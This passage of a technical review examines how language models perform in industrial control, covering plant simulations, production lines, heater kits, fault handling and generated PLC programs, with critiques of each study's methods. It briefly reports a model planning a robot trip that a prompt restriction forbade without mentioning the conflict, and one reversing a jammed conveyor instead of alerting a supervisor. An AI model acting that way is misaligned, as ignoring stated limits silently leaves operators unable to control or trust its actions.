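*Numbers Beat Words* (2026) found a similar effect when an LLM tuned two controllers that affected each other. Its cost score, where lower is better, was between 16.6 and 17.0 when the interaction was described in words, and between 18.6 and 27.1 when the LLM received only the matrix of numbers for the same interaction. In both studies, somebody had to know in advance which relationship mattered and put it into the prompt. Alhazmi learned about the missing field from the same scenarios that then confirmed the repair. Other conditions that the summary does not express clearly may remain undiscovered.

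### Perfect knowledge of the plant

As with the distillation gate, the forecasts started from the exact state of the simulated plant, here described by 50 variables. In a real plant, the composition readings would come from analysers, which McAvoy and Ye describe as less reliable than ordinary sensors.

The simulation may also have had access to the true disturbance. In the August version, Alhazmi wrote that it did not. But the December version calls the forecast exact and describes a pilot that replaced a "disturbance-aware" simulation with one without that access, which implies that the main runs used the disturbance-aware one. In the pilot, again with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, the change reduced the time without an operator from 100% to 84.5%. If so, the three trips are more troubling, because they happened despite better forecasts than any plant could have.

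The three-minute delay was also an assumption, but probably a less important one. In the example with the changed feed, the plant under reduced control tripped about three hours after the alarm, so a ten-minute delay would still have left time to act. A long server outage could have left too little time, but Alhazmi did not test one.

All the results come from one simulated plant. Each model ran only once for each combination of scenario and noise, so a repeat could produce trips in different episodes, or no trips at all.

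## Tests on laboratory equipment: production lines, heaters and web machines

Every forecast in the two simulated plants started from the plant's exact state, which nobody knows for a real machine. A real machine also keeps moving while the model generates its answer. Laboratory tests can show how much these differences matter, but few exist. Of the systems in this section, only the Stuttgart production lines and some small heaters were physical. Researchers simulated the mixing unit, the chemical reactor and the web machine, which moves a continuous sheet of material such as plastic film over rollers.

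### From an instruction to a robot's movements

In *Towards autonomous system* (2023), Xia, Shenoy and colleagues connected OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a language model now several generations old, to a modular production facility at the University of Stuttgart. The facility has modules for storage, inspection, machining, painting and laser work, and a transport robot carries workpieces between them.

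In one published example, a customer has returned a wooden nameplate and wants a painted logo on the back. The request goes through these steps:

1. Software takes descriptions of the modules from the digital twin and puts them into the manager agent's prompt, together with rules and worked examples.
2. The model writes a plan of seven skills. The facility should retrieve the nameplate, take it to the painting module, paint the logo, take it to inspection, test its quality, take it back to storage and store it.
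3. Software extracts the sequence, and the system that manages production orders calls the operator agent responsible for each skill.
4. For the first trip, the transport robot's operator agent lists five functions: dock at storage, load, undock, dock at the painting module, unload.
5. Each function has its own network address, which the model includes in its answer. A short program turns the text into a list of service calls, and the robot carries them out.

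The published prompts, shortened from the real ones, contain two apparent errors. One worked example pairs a request for a painted logo with laser printing, but the model still chose paint for the nameplate. The robot's prompt allows trips only between four modules, which do not include storage. The model planned a trip from storage anyway and did not mention the conflict. The plan was sensible, but it would have been a violation if the restriction had been intended.

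Xia and colleagues generated 50 plans for the manager agent's example. The facility could have executed 48 of them (96%) without an error, but four of those would have made the wrong product, leaving 44 (88%) that would have made the right one. Only three of the 50 plans (6%) used the smallest possible number of steps.

Xia's thesis also gives the figure of 88%, but describes the test as 50 distinct user tasks. The 2023 text is a draft of the conference paper, so the test may have changed before publication. If it did not, the figure measures how reliably the model handled one request, and is little evidence of how many different requests it could handle.

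This first version had no memory of earlier calls. Its prompts also left out live measurements, because the model had difficulty interpreting changing numbers. The 2024 system addressed both weaknesses with an event log that turns sensor signals into lines of text.

### Correct commands and plausible reasons

To test the 2024 system, Xia and colleagues had a person operate the production line by hand while the digital twin recorded the events. From these records they built 100 test cases, each with a prompt, some new events, and the command the model should give. The written procedure in the prompt covered 68 routine cases but gave no instructions for the unexpected events in the other 32. The model's command counted as correct only if it matched the one in the test case.

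| Model | All cases | Routine | Unexpected | All cases after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 87% | 50% | 95% |
| Qwen2-72B | 70% | 85% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2-7B | 65% | 63% | 69% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37% | 53% | 3% | 96% |
| Mistral 8×7B | 29% | 34% | 19% | 45% |

GPT-4o got every routine command right, but Xia acknowledges that a PLC handles simple, repetitive tasks more efficiently and reliably. The main reason to add a language model is that it can respond to unexpected events, but GPT-4o's responses to these events matched the reference in only 41% of cases.

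The strict scoring may have rejected some reasonable alternatives. In one case in the thesis, a conveyor failed to move forward, and the correct command was to alert the supervisor. The model instead ran the conveyor backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam. A human might well try the same, but reversing a jammed conveyor can also make the damage worse. The models in the simulated chemical plant also tended to act when they should have held back.

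Human raters also scored the model's reasons for its commands from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's reasons averaged 4.0 in the unexpected cases, although most of its commands in those cases were wrong. If the model served as an adviser, a supervisor who judged its advice by the stated reasons could approve many wrong commands.

The results after training look much better, but Xia and colleagues trained the models on the same set of cases they used for the test, so the unexpected events were no longer new to the models. This shows that even a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can learn the behaviour of one production line, but not that it can handle events outside its training. Qwen2-72B got worse after training with a method that needs less computation, which the researchers used because they had run out of computing capacity.

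The test also scored each command separately, so a wrong command never affected the events that followed. On a running line, a model that gets 87% of routine commands right would complete a six-command job without a mistake 43% of the time, if its errors are independent.

Xia and colleagues conclude that a model with less than 100% accuracy is not reliable enough to control the line directly, since its errors could stop production. They suggest using it as an assistant whose proposals a human supervisor approves. According to the thesis, people monitored the experiments continuously, and the results do not cover unsupervised use where safety is at stake. The approach also depends on an accurate digital twin and on good written descriptions of the equipment, which many factories lack.

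### Recovery routes through a state graph

After a fault, a plant often has to go through several operating modes in a permitted order before it can run normally again. Engineers draw these modes and the permitted changes between them as a state graph. In July 2025, Vyas and Mercangöz tested whether language models could find a route through such graphs, using models that newer ones have since replaced.

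Suppose state 0 is normal operation and leads to states 1 and 2. State 1 leads only to 2, and state 2 leads back to 0. A fault has left the plant in state 1.

1. **Propose.** The model writes the route 1 → 0.
2. **Simulate.** Software follows the route and finds that state 1 does not lead to state 0.
3. **Validate.** A checker reports the invalid step.
4. **Reprompt.** The next prompt includes this report and asks for a different route. The model writes 1 → 2 → 0, which is valid.

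When the five retries run out, the loop keeps the last route, even if it is invalid. The table averages the results over ten graph sizes, with 20 random graphs of each size.

| Model | First route valid | Valid after retries | Failures repaired by retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 53% | 61% | 16 of 94 |

Retries therefore helped the model that needed them less. Vyas and Mercangöz found that most retries produced a route the model had already tried, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid such routes.

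The task was also easier than the size of the graphs suggests. The largest graph had 25 states and 300 transitions, so each state led to 12 others on average. In a graph like this, a random goal is one step away about half the time and almost always within two.

An ordinary program can solve this problem with breadth-first search, which checks every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. It always finds a shortest route if one exists, and on a graph of this size it takes a tiny fraction of a second. The prompt lists breadth-first search among the agent's skills, but the model could only imitate the method in text. A language model might be more useful for working out the plant's current and target states from an operator's report, but the test supplied both.

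### Heaters that keep warming while the model responds

Vyas and Mercangöz also tested language models on real heaters. They used the Temperature Control Lab, a small teaching kit built around an Arduino microcontroller.

An earlier paper, *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, used a model as a thermostat. For 40 minutes, the model had to switch the heaters off above 27 °C and on below 25 °C. A checker compared each decision with this rule and had the model decide again if it was wrong.

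| Model | Decisions in 40 minutes | Correct at first | Correct after retries | Time outside 25–27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 554 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 1,174 s |
| GPT-4 | 128 | 93.8% | 96.1% | 1,337 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 394 | 72.5% | 90.0% | 931 s |
| GPT-3.5 | 423 | 60.0% | 85.3% | 949 s |

GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 but controlled the temperature worst. It made a decision only about every 19 seconds, and each command stayed in force until the next one. The heaters also kept releasing stored heat after they switched off, which raised the temperature further.

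Delay alone does not explain the results, because GPT-4o was the fastest model and almost always right, yet it spent more time outside the range than GPT-3.5. Differences in room temperature or starting conditions may have contributed, since Vyas and Mercangöz later reported that both made results on the kit hard to reproduce. The published counts for GPT-4o-mini do not match its percentages, so its accuracy is uncertain.

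The harder July 2025 test used two kits, with a fan blowing on one heater to imitate a fault. The model had to hold the average of the two temperatures at a setpoint by choosing a power between 0 and 0.3 W for each heater. One checker tested whether the command would bring the average closer to the setpoint, and another tested whether the powers were within range. When the retries ran out, the software applied the best command available.

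| Measure | Hardware | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 34.18 s | 12.49 s |
| Standard deviation | 16.86 s | 8.85 s |
| Longest response | 72.69 s | 93.00 s |
| Mean absolute error, PID | 0.76 °C | 0.21 °C |
| Mean absolute error, GPT-3.5 | 1.03 °C | 0.62 °C |
| Retries with GPT-3.5 (temperature, power) | 39, 20 | 19, 0 |

Responses took longer on the hardware because the heaters kept running on the old command while the model worked. If a checker rejected a proposal, the next prompt contained new readings, which no longer matched the state the model had started from. According to Vyas and Mercangöz, this conflicting information led to more retries. Each retry gave the temperatures more time to change.

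According to the constants in the prompt, each heater stores 2 joules per degree and loses about 0.019 W for every degree above room temperature, so its time constant is 2/0.019, or about 105 s. During an average response of 34 s, a heater's temperature would therefore move 28% of the way to where it would settle under the old command. During the longest response, it would move halfway.

In the digital twin, the researchers paused the simulated heaters while the model generated a response, then advanced them in 30-second steps. This made the runs repeatable but hid the effect of delay, because the temperature did not change during a response, which could take 93 seconds. The errors in the twin therefore reflect only the quality of the decisions. Even with delay excluded, GPT-3.5's error was about three times that of PID.

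On the hardware, GPT-3.5's error was only 35% larger than PID's, and the paper's abstract describes the performance as similar. But PID's error was more than three times as large on the hardware as in the twin. Draughts, sensor noise and varying starting conditions probably raised both errors, which would make the difference between the controllers look smaller in relative terms.

Newer models did not do better in the twin. The error was 0.82 °C for GPT-4o, 1.29 °C for GPT-4o-mini, and 1.88 and 2.12 °C for two Llama models running on a local graphics card.

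### Faulty physics in the reasoning

The heater prompts included the heaters' mass, surface area and heat-loss constants, and an instruction to predict the temperatures after 30 seconds. Some of the model's calculations that Vyas and Mercangöz reproduce contain basic errors. In one, the model gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter. In another, it counted all the electrical energy as a rise in temperature and ignored the heat lost to the room.

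Such errors grow with the length of the forecast. The model's prediction was higher than the correct equation's result by 0.09 °C after 3 seconds and by 3.31 °C after 30. The heater warmed by about 0.6 °C in those 30 seconds, but the model predicted about 3.9 °C, close to the rise expected with no heat loss.

The model also treated the whole interval as a single step instead of recalculating the heat loss as the temperature changed. One such calculation predicted that a heater would cool to 11.6 °C in a room at 20 °C. This is impossible because the kit has no refrigeration and a fan cannot cool a heater below the air temperature.

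A few lines of ordinary code solve these equations correctly, so the model should not have to forecast temperatures in text when it can call a simulation as a tool, as Alhazmi's agents did in the chemical plant.

### Faults in a simulated mixing unit and reactor

The same group at Imperial College London then worked with Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg on faults in larger equipment. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, simulated a mixing module that fills three tanks and empties them one after another into a fourth. A pipe was clogged, so the agent had to operate the valves in the right order and raise the pump's power to maintain the flow. The researchers compared three ways of describing the module in the prompt.

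| Description of the module | GPT-4o: correct actions | GPT-4o: retries | GPT-4o-mini: correct actions | GPT-4o-mini: retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15 of 15 | 1 | 13 of 15 | 6 |
| State machine and piping diagram | 14 of 15 | 5 | 13 of 15 | 9 |
| Simulation code | 12 of 15 | 6 | 12 of 15 | 10 |

Plain text worked best and used the fewest tokens. Every action that either model left out was a pump action, which counteracts the clog. A score of 12 out of 15 can therefore mean that the agent ran the routine sequence well but neglected the fault.

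Each score describes a single case. Gill and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero and expected identical prompts to give identical answers, which would reduce the need for repeated runs. But rounding on a shared server can change answers even at temperature zero, so a difference of one or two actions is weak evidence that one format is better.

The published algorithm used for the test also has a serious weakness. When the retries run out, it sends the last action to the plant even though the checker has rejected it, which does no damage in a simulation. The paper's general design instead hands control to a safety system if the agent finds no valid action.

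In the follow-up study, *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) corrected this by switching to a fixed fallback when the retries ran out and, in the reactor test, counting such runs as failures. They also stored engineering knowledge about each plant in a graph database, and software retrieved the relevant part for each prompt. They tested five faults on the mixing module and three on a simulated stirred-tank reactor, running each model ten times on each fault.

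| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing module: worn pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing module: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing module: three other faults | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: worn pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The paper's totals for the mixing module are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, which apparently include ten runs without a fault. For the reactor, they are 28 of 30 and 23 of 30.

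GPT-4o-mini mostly failed by repeating errors after feedback. With the worn pump, it switched on everything the recovery plan required, but it often also switched on the main pump, which the plan avoided. Retries fixed four of the nine runs that needed them. With the faulty sensor, it chose a route that bypassed working equipment, and retries fixed two of six runs. With the stuck cooling valve, retries fixed none of six.

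The knowledge graph listed the pumps and valves for each operating state, so a simple lookup would have avoided the extra pump. Vyas and colleagues recommend restricting the model to the devices permitted for the chosen route. This would prevent the error but leave few choices to the model.

The reactor required more judgement. Its reaction releases heat, and three PID loops control the temperature, liquid level and inflow. When deposits on the cooling surface block the flow of heat, the cooling valve opens fully but the temperature still rises. In the published example, the model lowered the inflow setpoint, which reduced the heat released and kept the plant running at lower production.

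A complete mixing run with GPT-4.1-mini took 32.7 s on average. Each planning call took 2.4 s and each action call 2.2 s, and repeated steps, database queries, simulation and checks took up the rest of the time. Vyas and colleagues consider this fast enough for batch processes and supervision but not for strict real-time control.

The task was easier than it would be in a plant because separate software identified the fault and passed it to the model, whereas Alhazmi's agents had to diagnose the fault themselves. The checks may also have used a perfect model of the process, since *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a reactor simulation with the same three setpoints in which the simulated plant itself serves as the digital twin. A twin can test a remedy only for a fault that engineers have already modelled.

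*OperAItor* (2026), a newer study, compared several kinds of check on a simulated plant with a reactor and a distillation column, and found that checks did not always help. In one set of tests with GPT-5 nano, checking commands with a digital twin led to fewer plant stops than checking whether they could be executed. In another set, one group of rule checks helped Llama 3.2 but increased stops with Qwen3 8B. Using a second language model as a judge sometimes made results worse. The configurations also differed in how they planned and gave feedback, so the checks alone may not explain these differences.

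### Tuning the controller of a web machine

A language model can also adjust a controller between runs, outside the control loop. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, first released in November 2025, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to machines that print or coat a moving web. If the web's tension is wrong, the material can wrinkle, tear or move out of line.

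Tension changes quickly because it depends on small differences in speed between neighbouring rollers. For a stretch of web of length L and stiffness EA, a speed difference Δv initially changes the tension T at a rate of

dT/dt ≈ (EA / L) · Δv

With the study's values of 2,200 N and 1.2 m, a speed difference of 1 mm/s changes the tension by about 1.8 N every second. The target tensions were between 20 and 44 N, so a model that took 34 s to respond could not control the tension directly.

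The language model instead tuned a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a conventional controller that multiplies the measured state by fixed gains, u = −K · x. An optimisation computes K in advance, and each calculation of u takes less than a microsecond.

The language model first tunes and compares PID, MPC and LQR controllers in a simulation of the machine. After the selected controller has run on the machine, the model examines the errors and proposes new settings. A safety filter tests these settings in the simulation and lets them reach the machine only if the motor commands stay within their limits and do not change too abruptly, overall performance improves, and the largest error stays acceptable even if the machine differs somewhat from the simulation.

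Li and colleagues used a second simulation in place of the machine in their experiments, although the abstract describes a test on a laboratory-scale system. They list tests on physical equipment as future work. They gave the two simulations different values for stiffness, friction and other properties to imitate the difference between a model and a real machine. The friction coefficient, for example, was 10 in the simulation used for checking and 15 in the one replacing the machine.

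One test raised the target tension in part of the web from 20 to 44 N. Another increased the web's speed tenfold without changing the target tension. The table gives the root-mean-square tension error, which weights large deviations more heavily.

| Controller | Change of tension target | Change of speed |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, first settings | 2.36 N | 1.67 N |
| LQR after one adjustment | 1.43 N | 0.79 N |
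| LQR after two adjustments | 1.04 N | 0.45 N |
| LQR after three adjustments | – | 0.29 N |
| MPC for comparison | 1.62 N | 1.01 N |

The adjustments reduced the error by 56% in the tension test and 82% in the speed test. All five adjusted settings improved on the previous ones, although the safety filter used an inaccurate simulation.

The comparison with MPC is less convincing. The LQR controller went through two or three rounds of correction based on data from the stand-in machine, while the study reports only one version of MPC. Some of LQR's advantage may come from this extra tuning. A fairer comparison would give MPC the same number of rounds and also test LQR gains tuned by an ordinary optimisation program.

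The two simulations also used the same equations with different parameter values. Both assumed that the web never slips on the rollers and that rollers without motors have no effect. On a real machine where the web slips, no choice of parameter values would make the simulation correct, and the filter could approve a harmful change. The tests also ran at low speeds, from 0.01 to 0.10 m/s, and Li and colleagues note that tension and speed affect each other more strongly at production speeds.

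### What small equipment can show about a plant

The heater test revealed a problem with retries that the paused simulation had hidden. In the Stuttgart work, some machine functions worked only through the manufacturer's own software, so Xia and colleagues could not easily give the agents separate functions to call. Older factories are likely to have the same difficulty.

Results about delay apply to a plant only if the model's response time is a similar fraction of the process's time constant. A response of 34 s is about a third of the heater's time constant, but it would be about 1% for a large tank with a time constant of an hour. Small equipment can therefore make delay look worse than it would be in a slow plant. The heater results are far too optimistic for web tension, which changes much faster than the heater's temperature.

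A production line can often tolerate delay because a workpiece can wait on a conveyor. The line loses output, but the product usually stays intact. A reaction that releases heat continues while the model responds, so a delay that only slows production in Stuttgart could be dangerous in a reactor.

Laboratory equipment also limits the harm an error can do. With the constants in the prompt, a heater at its maximum of 0.3 W would settle at about 36 °C in a 20 °C room, so no command within that range could overheat the kit. An accident-free run on such equipment is therefore no evidence that the agent would be safe in a plant where a wrong setpoint can burst a vessel.

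A single pair of heaters also has few connected parts. In a plant, a change in one unit can disturb several others and set off many alarms at once. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that their equipment did not reproduce such interactions and that they based their fault scenarios on abstract graphs, not real alarm records.

The tests were also short. The 53 recorded responses on the two-heater hardware add up to about half an hour. A fault that occurs once a month in a plant would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in that time.

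## Writing controller programs before operation

The agents described so far had to respond while the equipment ran. If a language model instead writes the controller's program in advance, its delay and variation stay out of the control loop. It hardly matters if the model takes an hour or would write a different program the next time, because engineers review and load only one version before operation.

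The remaining question is whether that version is right. Some mistakes appear only after a particular sequence of events.

### A motor that restarts by itself

Most PLC programs use the languages of the international standard IEC 61131-3. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists five. The three graphical languages are ladder diagrams, which look like drawings of relay circuits; function block diagrams, which connect ready-made blocks with lines; and sequential function charts, which show steps and the conditions for moving between them. The two text languages are instruction list, which resembles assembly code, and Structured Text, which resembles Pascal. Most research on language models uses Structured Text because it is the closest to ordinary programming languages.

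Suppose a motor has to start when an operator presses Start and keep running after the operator lets go. It has to stop when the operator presses Stop, and stay off until the next press of Start. A model might write:

```
FUNCTION_BLOCK MotorControl
VAR_INPUT
    Start, Stop : BOOL;
END_VAR
VAR_OUTPUT
    Motor : BOOL;
END_VAR
VAR
    Run : BOOL;
END_VAR

IF Start THEN
    Run := TRUE;
END_IF;
Motor := Run AND NOT Stop;
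END_FUNCTION_BLOCK
```

This code compiles. Run keeps its value from one scan to the next, so the motor keeps running after the operator releases Start. But no line sets Run back to FALSE.

| Scan | Start | Stop | Run | Motor | Motor should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | **0** |
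| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The motor stops at scan 4, but only while the operator holds the Stop button. When the operator releases it at scan 5, the motor starts again, perhaps while someone is reaching into the machine. A tester who presses each button once and watches the motor respond would find nothing wrong. A test that checks only the last scan would also miss the fault, because by then the operator has pressed Start again. The correct logic is `Run := (Run OR Start) AND NOT Stop;` followed by `Motor := Run;`.

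### Compilers and model checkers

A compiler can accept a faulty program because it checks only things like grammar, types and names. In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) therefore added a model checker, which tests a property against every possible sequence of inputs. A language model wrote a design and then the code, the system sent it any errors the checks found, and an engineer could also step in. With the GPT and Llama models of the time, the share of successful programs rose from 47% to 72%.

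A model checker either proves a property or returns a sequence of inputs that breaks it. For the motor, an obvious property is that it never runs while someone is pressing Stop:

Stop → not Motor

The faulty program passes, since its last assignment guarantees this in every scan. Another property exposes the mistake. With Motor′ for the motor's value in the previous scan, it reads:

(not Motor′ and not Start) → not Motor

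In words, a motor that is off stays off unless someone presses Start. The checker would reject the program and return a sequence like the one in the table.

These two properties are not enough, because a program that never starts the motor satisfies both. The specification must also require that pressing Start without Stop turns the motor on, and that a running motor keeps running until someone presses Stop. Together, the four properties determine what the motor should do in every case, but they are longer than the correct logic. Nobody is likely to write a complete set for a larger program, and the proof covers only the properties that someone wrote.

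A checker that works on the program alone also has no model of the plant. It lets the sensors take any value in any scan, so a proof of safety holds even for readings that could never occur. But the checker can't show that the plant will ever produce the reading a program is waiting for.

In LLM4PLC, the model checker examined a model of the design that the language model had written, so it could miss errors made in turning the design into code. Agents4PLC, which followed later in 2024, checked a translation of the code itself. It divided the work among agents that looked up reference material, planned, wrote code, debugged and validated. If repeated repairs failed, it tried another plan. In one published example, the property to be checked was that an LED must be on when the first of two buttons is pressed and the second is not. A program that left the LED on permanently would also pass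 if this were the only property checked.

### Running the program before delivery

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, describe a newer system from the manufacturers Midea and KUKA, first released in August 2026. It makes tests of the running program a condition for delivery, and it works inside an existing PLC project:

1. Software collects the project's variable names and the interfaces of its function blocks.
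2. The language model writes the requested logic.
3. The model reviews the code against an engineer-written checklist, which asks, for example, whether every output receives a value and which of two competing commands takes priority.
4. A compiler builds the whole project.
5. A test copy runs on a PLC runtime. The system forces inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with what the model expects from the requirement.
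6. If a check fails, the model receives the results and revises the code, at most twice for each check. Any edit cancels all earlier passes, so the system cannot deliver a program on the strength of tests of an older version.

In one task, part of a coking refinery needed a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. The model's first version compiled but used 2,500 for both conditions. The error appeared when the runtime test forced a low flow. The model corrected the setpoint selection, and the new version passed both cases.

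Tu and colleagues tested SemaPLC with seven language models on 65 project tasks. They scored each program from 0 to 100 by how much of its output matched that of a hidden reference program in up to six scenarios. SemaPLC averaged 52.2, and the best of three earlier systems averaged 31.4. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, the difference almost disappeared (65.4 against 63.6 for Agents4PLC). On 117 smaller tasks, SemaPLC passed 72.6% and Agents4PLC 63.9%, but a program could violate up to one in five of its formal properties and still pass.

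An experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash added the checks one at a time:

| Checks in use | Projects that compile | Output score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Checklist review | 70.8% | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| Review and compiler | 83.1% | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| Review, compiler and runtime test | 84.6% | 54.1 | 129,000 |

The runtime test barely changed how many projects compiled but raised the output score by 10.4 points, so it mostly caught mistakes that a compiler cannot detect. With every check in place, 24.4% of the outputs still had wrong values and 18.2% were missing.

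Runtime tests also cover programs that the model checker cannot analyse. In a separate set of 1,293 generated programs, the checker reached a verdict on about three quarters of the properties for programs without timers or decimal numbers. It reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties for the 32 programs with on-delay timers. Plants use these timers for ordinary tasks, such as giving a pump time to build up pressure.

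Tu and colleagues, citing internal project reports, give an average saving in development time of 45%. They do not say how many projects this covers or how the teams measured it.

### Generated programs in simulated plants

A test with forced inputs still leaves out the plant's response. For the *PLCWorld* benchmark, Kim, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) connected generated programs to simulated equipment. After each scan, the simulated devices respond to the program's outputs, and their new positions determine the next sensor readings.

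Suppose a program closes a gripper, waits 0.15 s and raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, and the program works if the gripper closes in 0.1 s. If the gripper takes 0.2 s, the lift rises without the workpiece. A correct program would wait for a sensor to confirm the grip before raising the lift.

The benchmark has 100 tasks, half in motion control and half in material handling. Kim and colleagues based the tasks on control logic in 2,201 industrial files and documents, and four practitioners reviewed the tasks. Each task has several conditions, such as a faster or slower device, for a total of 473 cases. An easy task involves a single function, a medium one coordinates several functions of one job, and a hard one has independent jobs that share equipment. Six models each wrote three programs per task, without tools or a chance to revise. In the table, a program is accepted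 if it has valid syntax and the required inputs and outputs.

| Model | Cases with an accepted program | Success, all cases | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 62.7% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.5% | 61.2% | 97.5% | 82.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 53.4% | 79.9% | 68.7% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.5% | 49.2% | 81.1% | 71.7% | 3.1% |
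| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.1% | 38.3% | 74.5% | 50.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 2.2% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 almost always wrote an acceptable program, but 37% of the cases with an accepted program ended in failure, a safety violation or both. Hard tasks also have far more inputs and outputs than easy ones, so sharing equipment may not be the only reason their success rates are lower. Newer models are now available and may do better.

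The simulator scored safety separately because a program can finish its task and still break a safety rule. GPT-5.5's programs did this in 16 of their 889 successful cases. On the hard tasks, they broke a safety rule in 65% of the motion cases and 32% of the handling cases that reached the simulated plant.

The most common fault in GPT-5.5's 520 bad cases was failing to validly complete the task by the deadline (83%). In 43% of the cases, the program did not maintain a finished state or completion signal, and in 30% it gave conflicting commands or violated an interlock. A case could have several faults. Lack of time was rarely the problem, since doubling the deadline changed the models' success rates by less than 1.4 percentage points.

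Kim and colleagues also adapted four systems that check and repair their own code, and ran them all with GPT-5.5. In the matching run, GPT-5.5 alone succeeded in 61.1% of cases, compared with 63.0% for AutoPLC, which repairs code using compiler messages, 57.9% for LLM4PLC, 55.4% for SemaPLC and 52.9% for Agents4PLC. The choice of tasks could explain each of these differences from GPT-5.5 alone. On a sample of 18 tasks, SemaPLC used about 45 times as many tokens as the model alone.

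SemaPLC did much worse here than its developers reported. The adaptation and its limits on time and model calls may have contributed, and the earlier comparison had also shown little benefit with GPT-5.5. But SemaPLC's own checks passed the programs for 89 of the 100 tasks, and those programs succeeded in only 242 of 414 cases and broke a safety rule in 81.

Formal verification was a better sign of success when it produced a proof. Agents4PLC proved its properties for 11 tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases with no safety violations. The model checker ran out of time on 69 other tasks, and the 11 may have been easier.

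### Comparing every scan

The other October 2026 benchmark, in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, has no simulated plant but tests the program in more detail. It gives a generated program and a hidden reference the same inputs and compares all their outputs after every scan. Its 301 tasks are mostly short, with a median of 29 lines of code, two inputs and two outputs. The table shows the results when each model wrote one program per task without feedback.

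| Model | Compiles | Matches the reference in every scan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 84.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.0% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.4% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.1% | 58.5% |

Across all systems, including three that repair code using compiler messages, 84.0% of programs compiled and 72.1% behaved correctly. Without feedback, the models succeeded in 87% of tasks whose reference program had up to 20 lines, but in only 49% of those whose reference had more than 80. This effect of length helps explain why GPT-4o passed 73% of these tasks but only 2% of the PLCWorld cases, where it seldom wrote an acceptable program. The gap between valid and correct code also appears outside PLCs. In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested seven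 models, most of them small, on 18 specialised languages and found that on average 31% of programs had valid syntax and 12% behaved correctly.

A reviewer sorted 157 behavioural failures from five of the models by their main cause:

| Fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing update of an output | 27.4% |
| Arithmetic or boundary error | 22.3% |
| Timing, or blocks called in the wrong order | 15.9% |
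| Wrong reset or priority | 9.6% |
| Stored value lost or overwritten | 8.9% |
| Missed or false signal edge | 8.3% |
| Wrong starting value | 5.7% |
| Rounding | 1.9% |

The faulty motor program would probably count as a reset error. In another example, GPT-4o had to write a shift register, a row of four bits in which each bit takes its left neighbour's old value. Its program updated the bits from left to right, so the new first value spread through the whole row. When a 0 entered a row of 1111, the result was 0000 instead of 0111. Two scans later, a reset cleared both programs' registers and the outputs agreed again.

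Such agreement makes the choice of observation times important. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of the 157 failures, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. Some of these differences would be harmless in a plant. In one task, for example, a light came on one scan late.

### Diagrams for whole plant sections

Engineers at large plants usually start from a control narrative, a document that describes in prose how each section of the plant should work. Vendors already sell chat assistants that write short pieces of code, but *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for turning a whole narrative into function block diagrams. The system, developed at the automation company ABB, splits the text into sections and identifies the control strategy in each, such as keeping two flows in a fixed ratio. GPT-5 then selects and connects the blocks,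 and ordinary software draws the diagram.

The test used ten narratives with 65 sections, covering plants such as a refinery, a paper mill and a fertiliser factory. An LLM generated the narratives because real ones are confidential, and control engineers checked them. GPT-5 chose the right strategy in every section, made 98.6% of the strategy's connections correctly and set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly. One of the wrong connections fed a valve's feedback signal into a PID controller.

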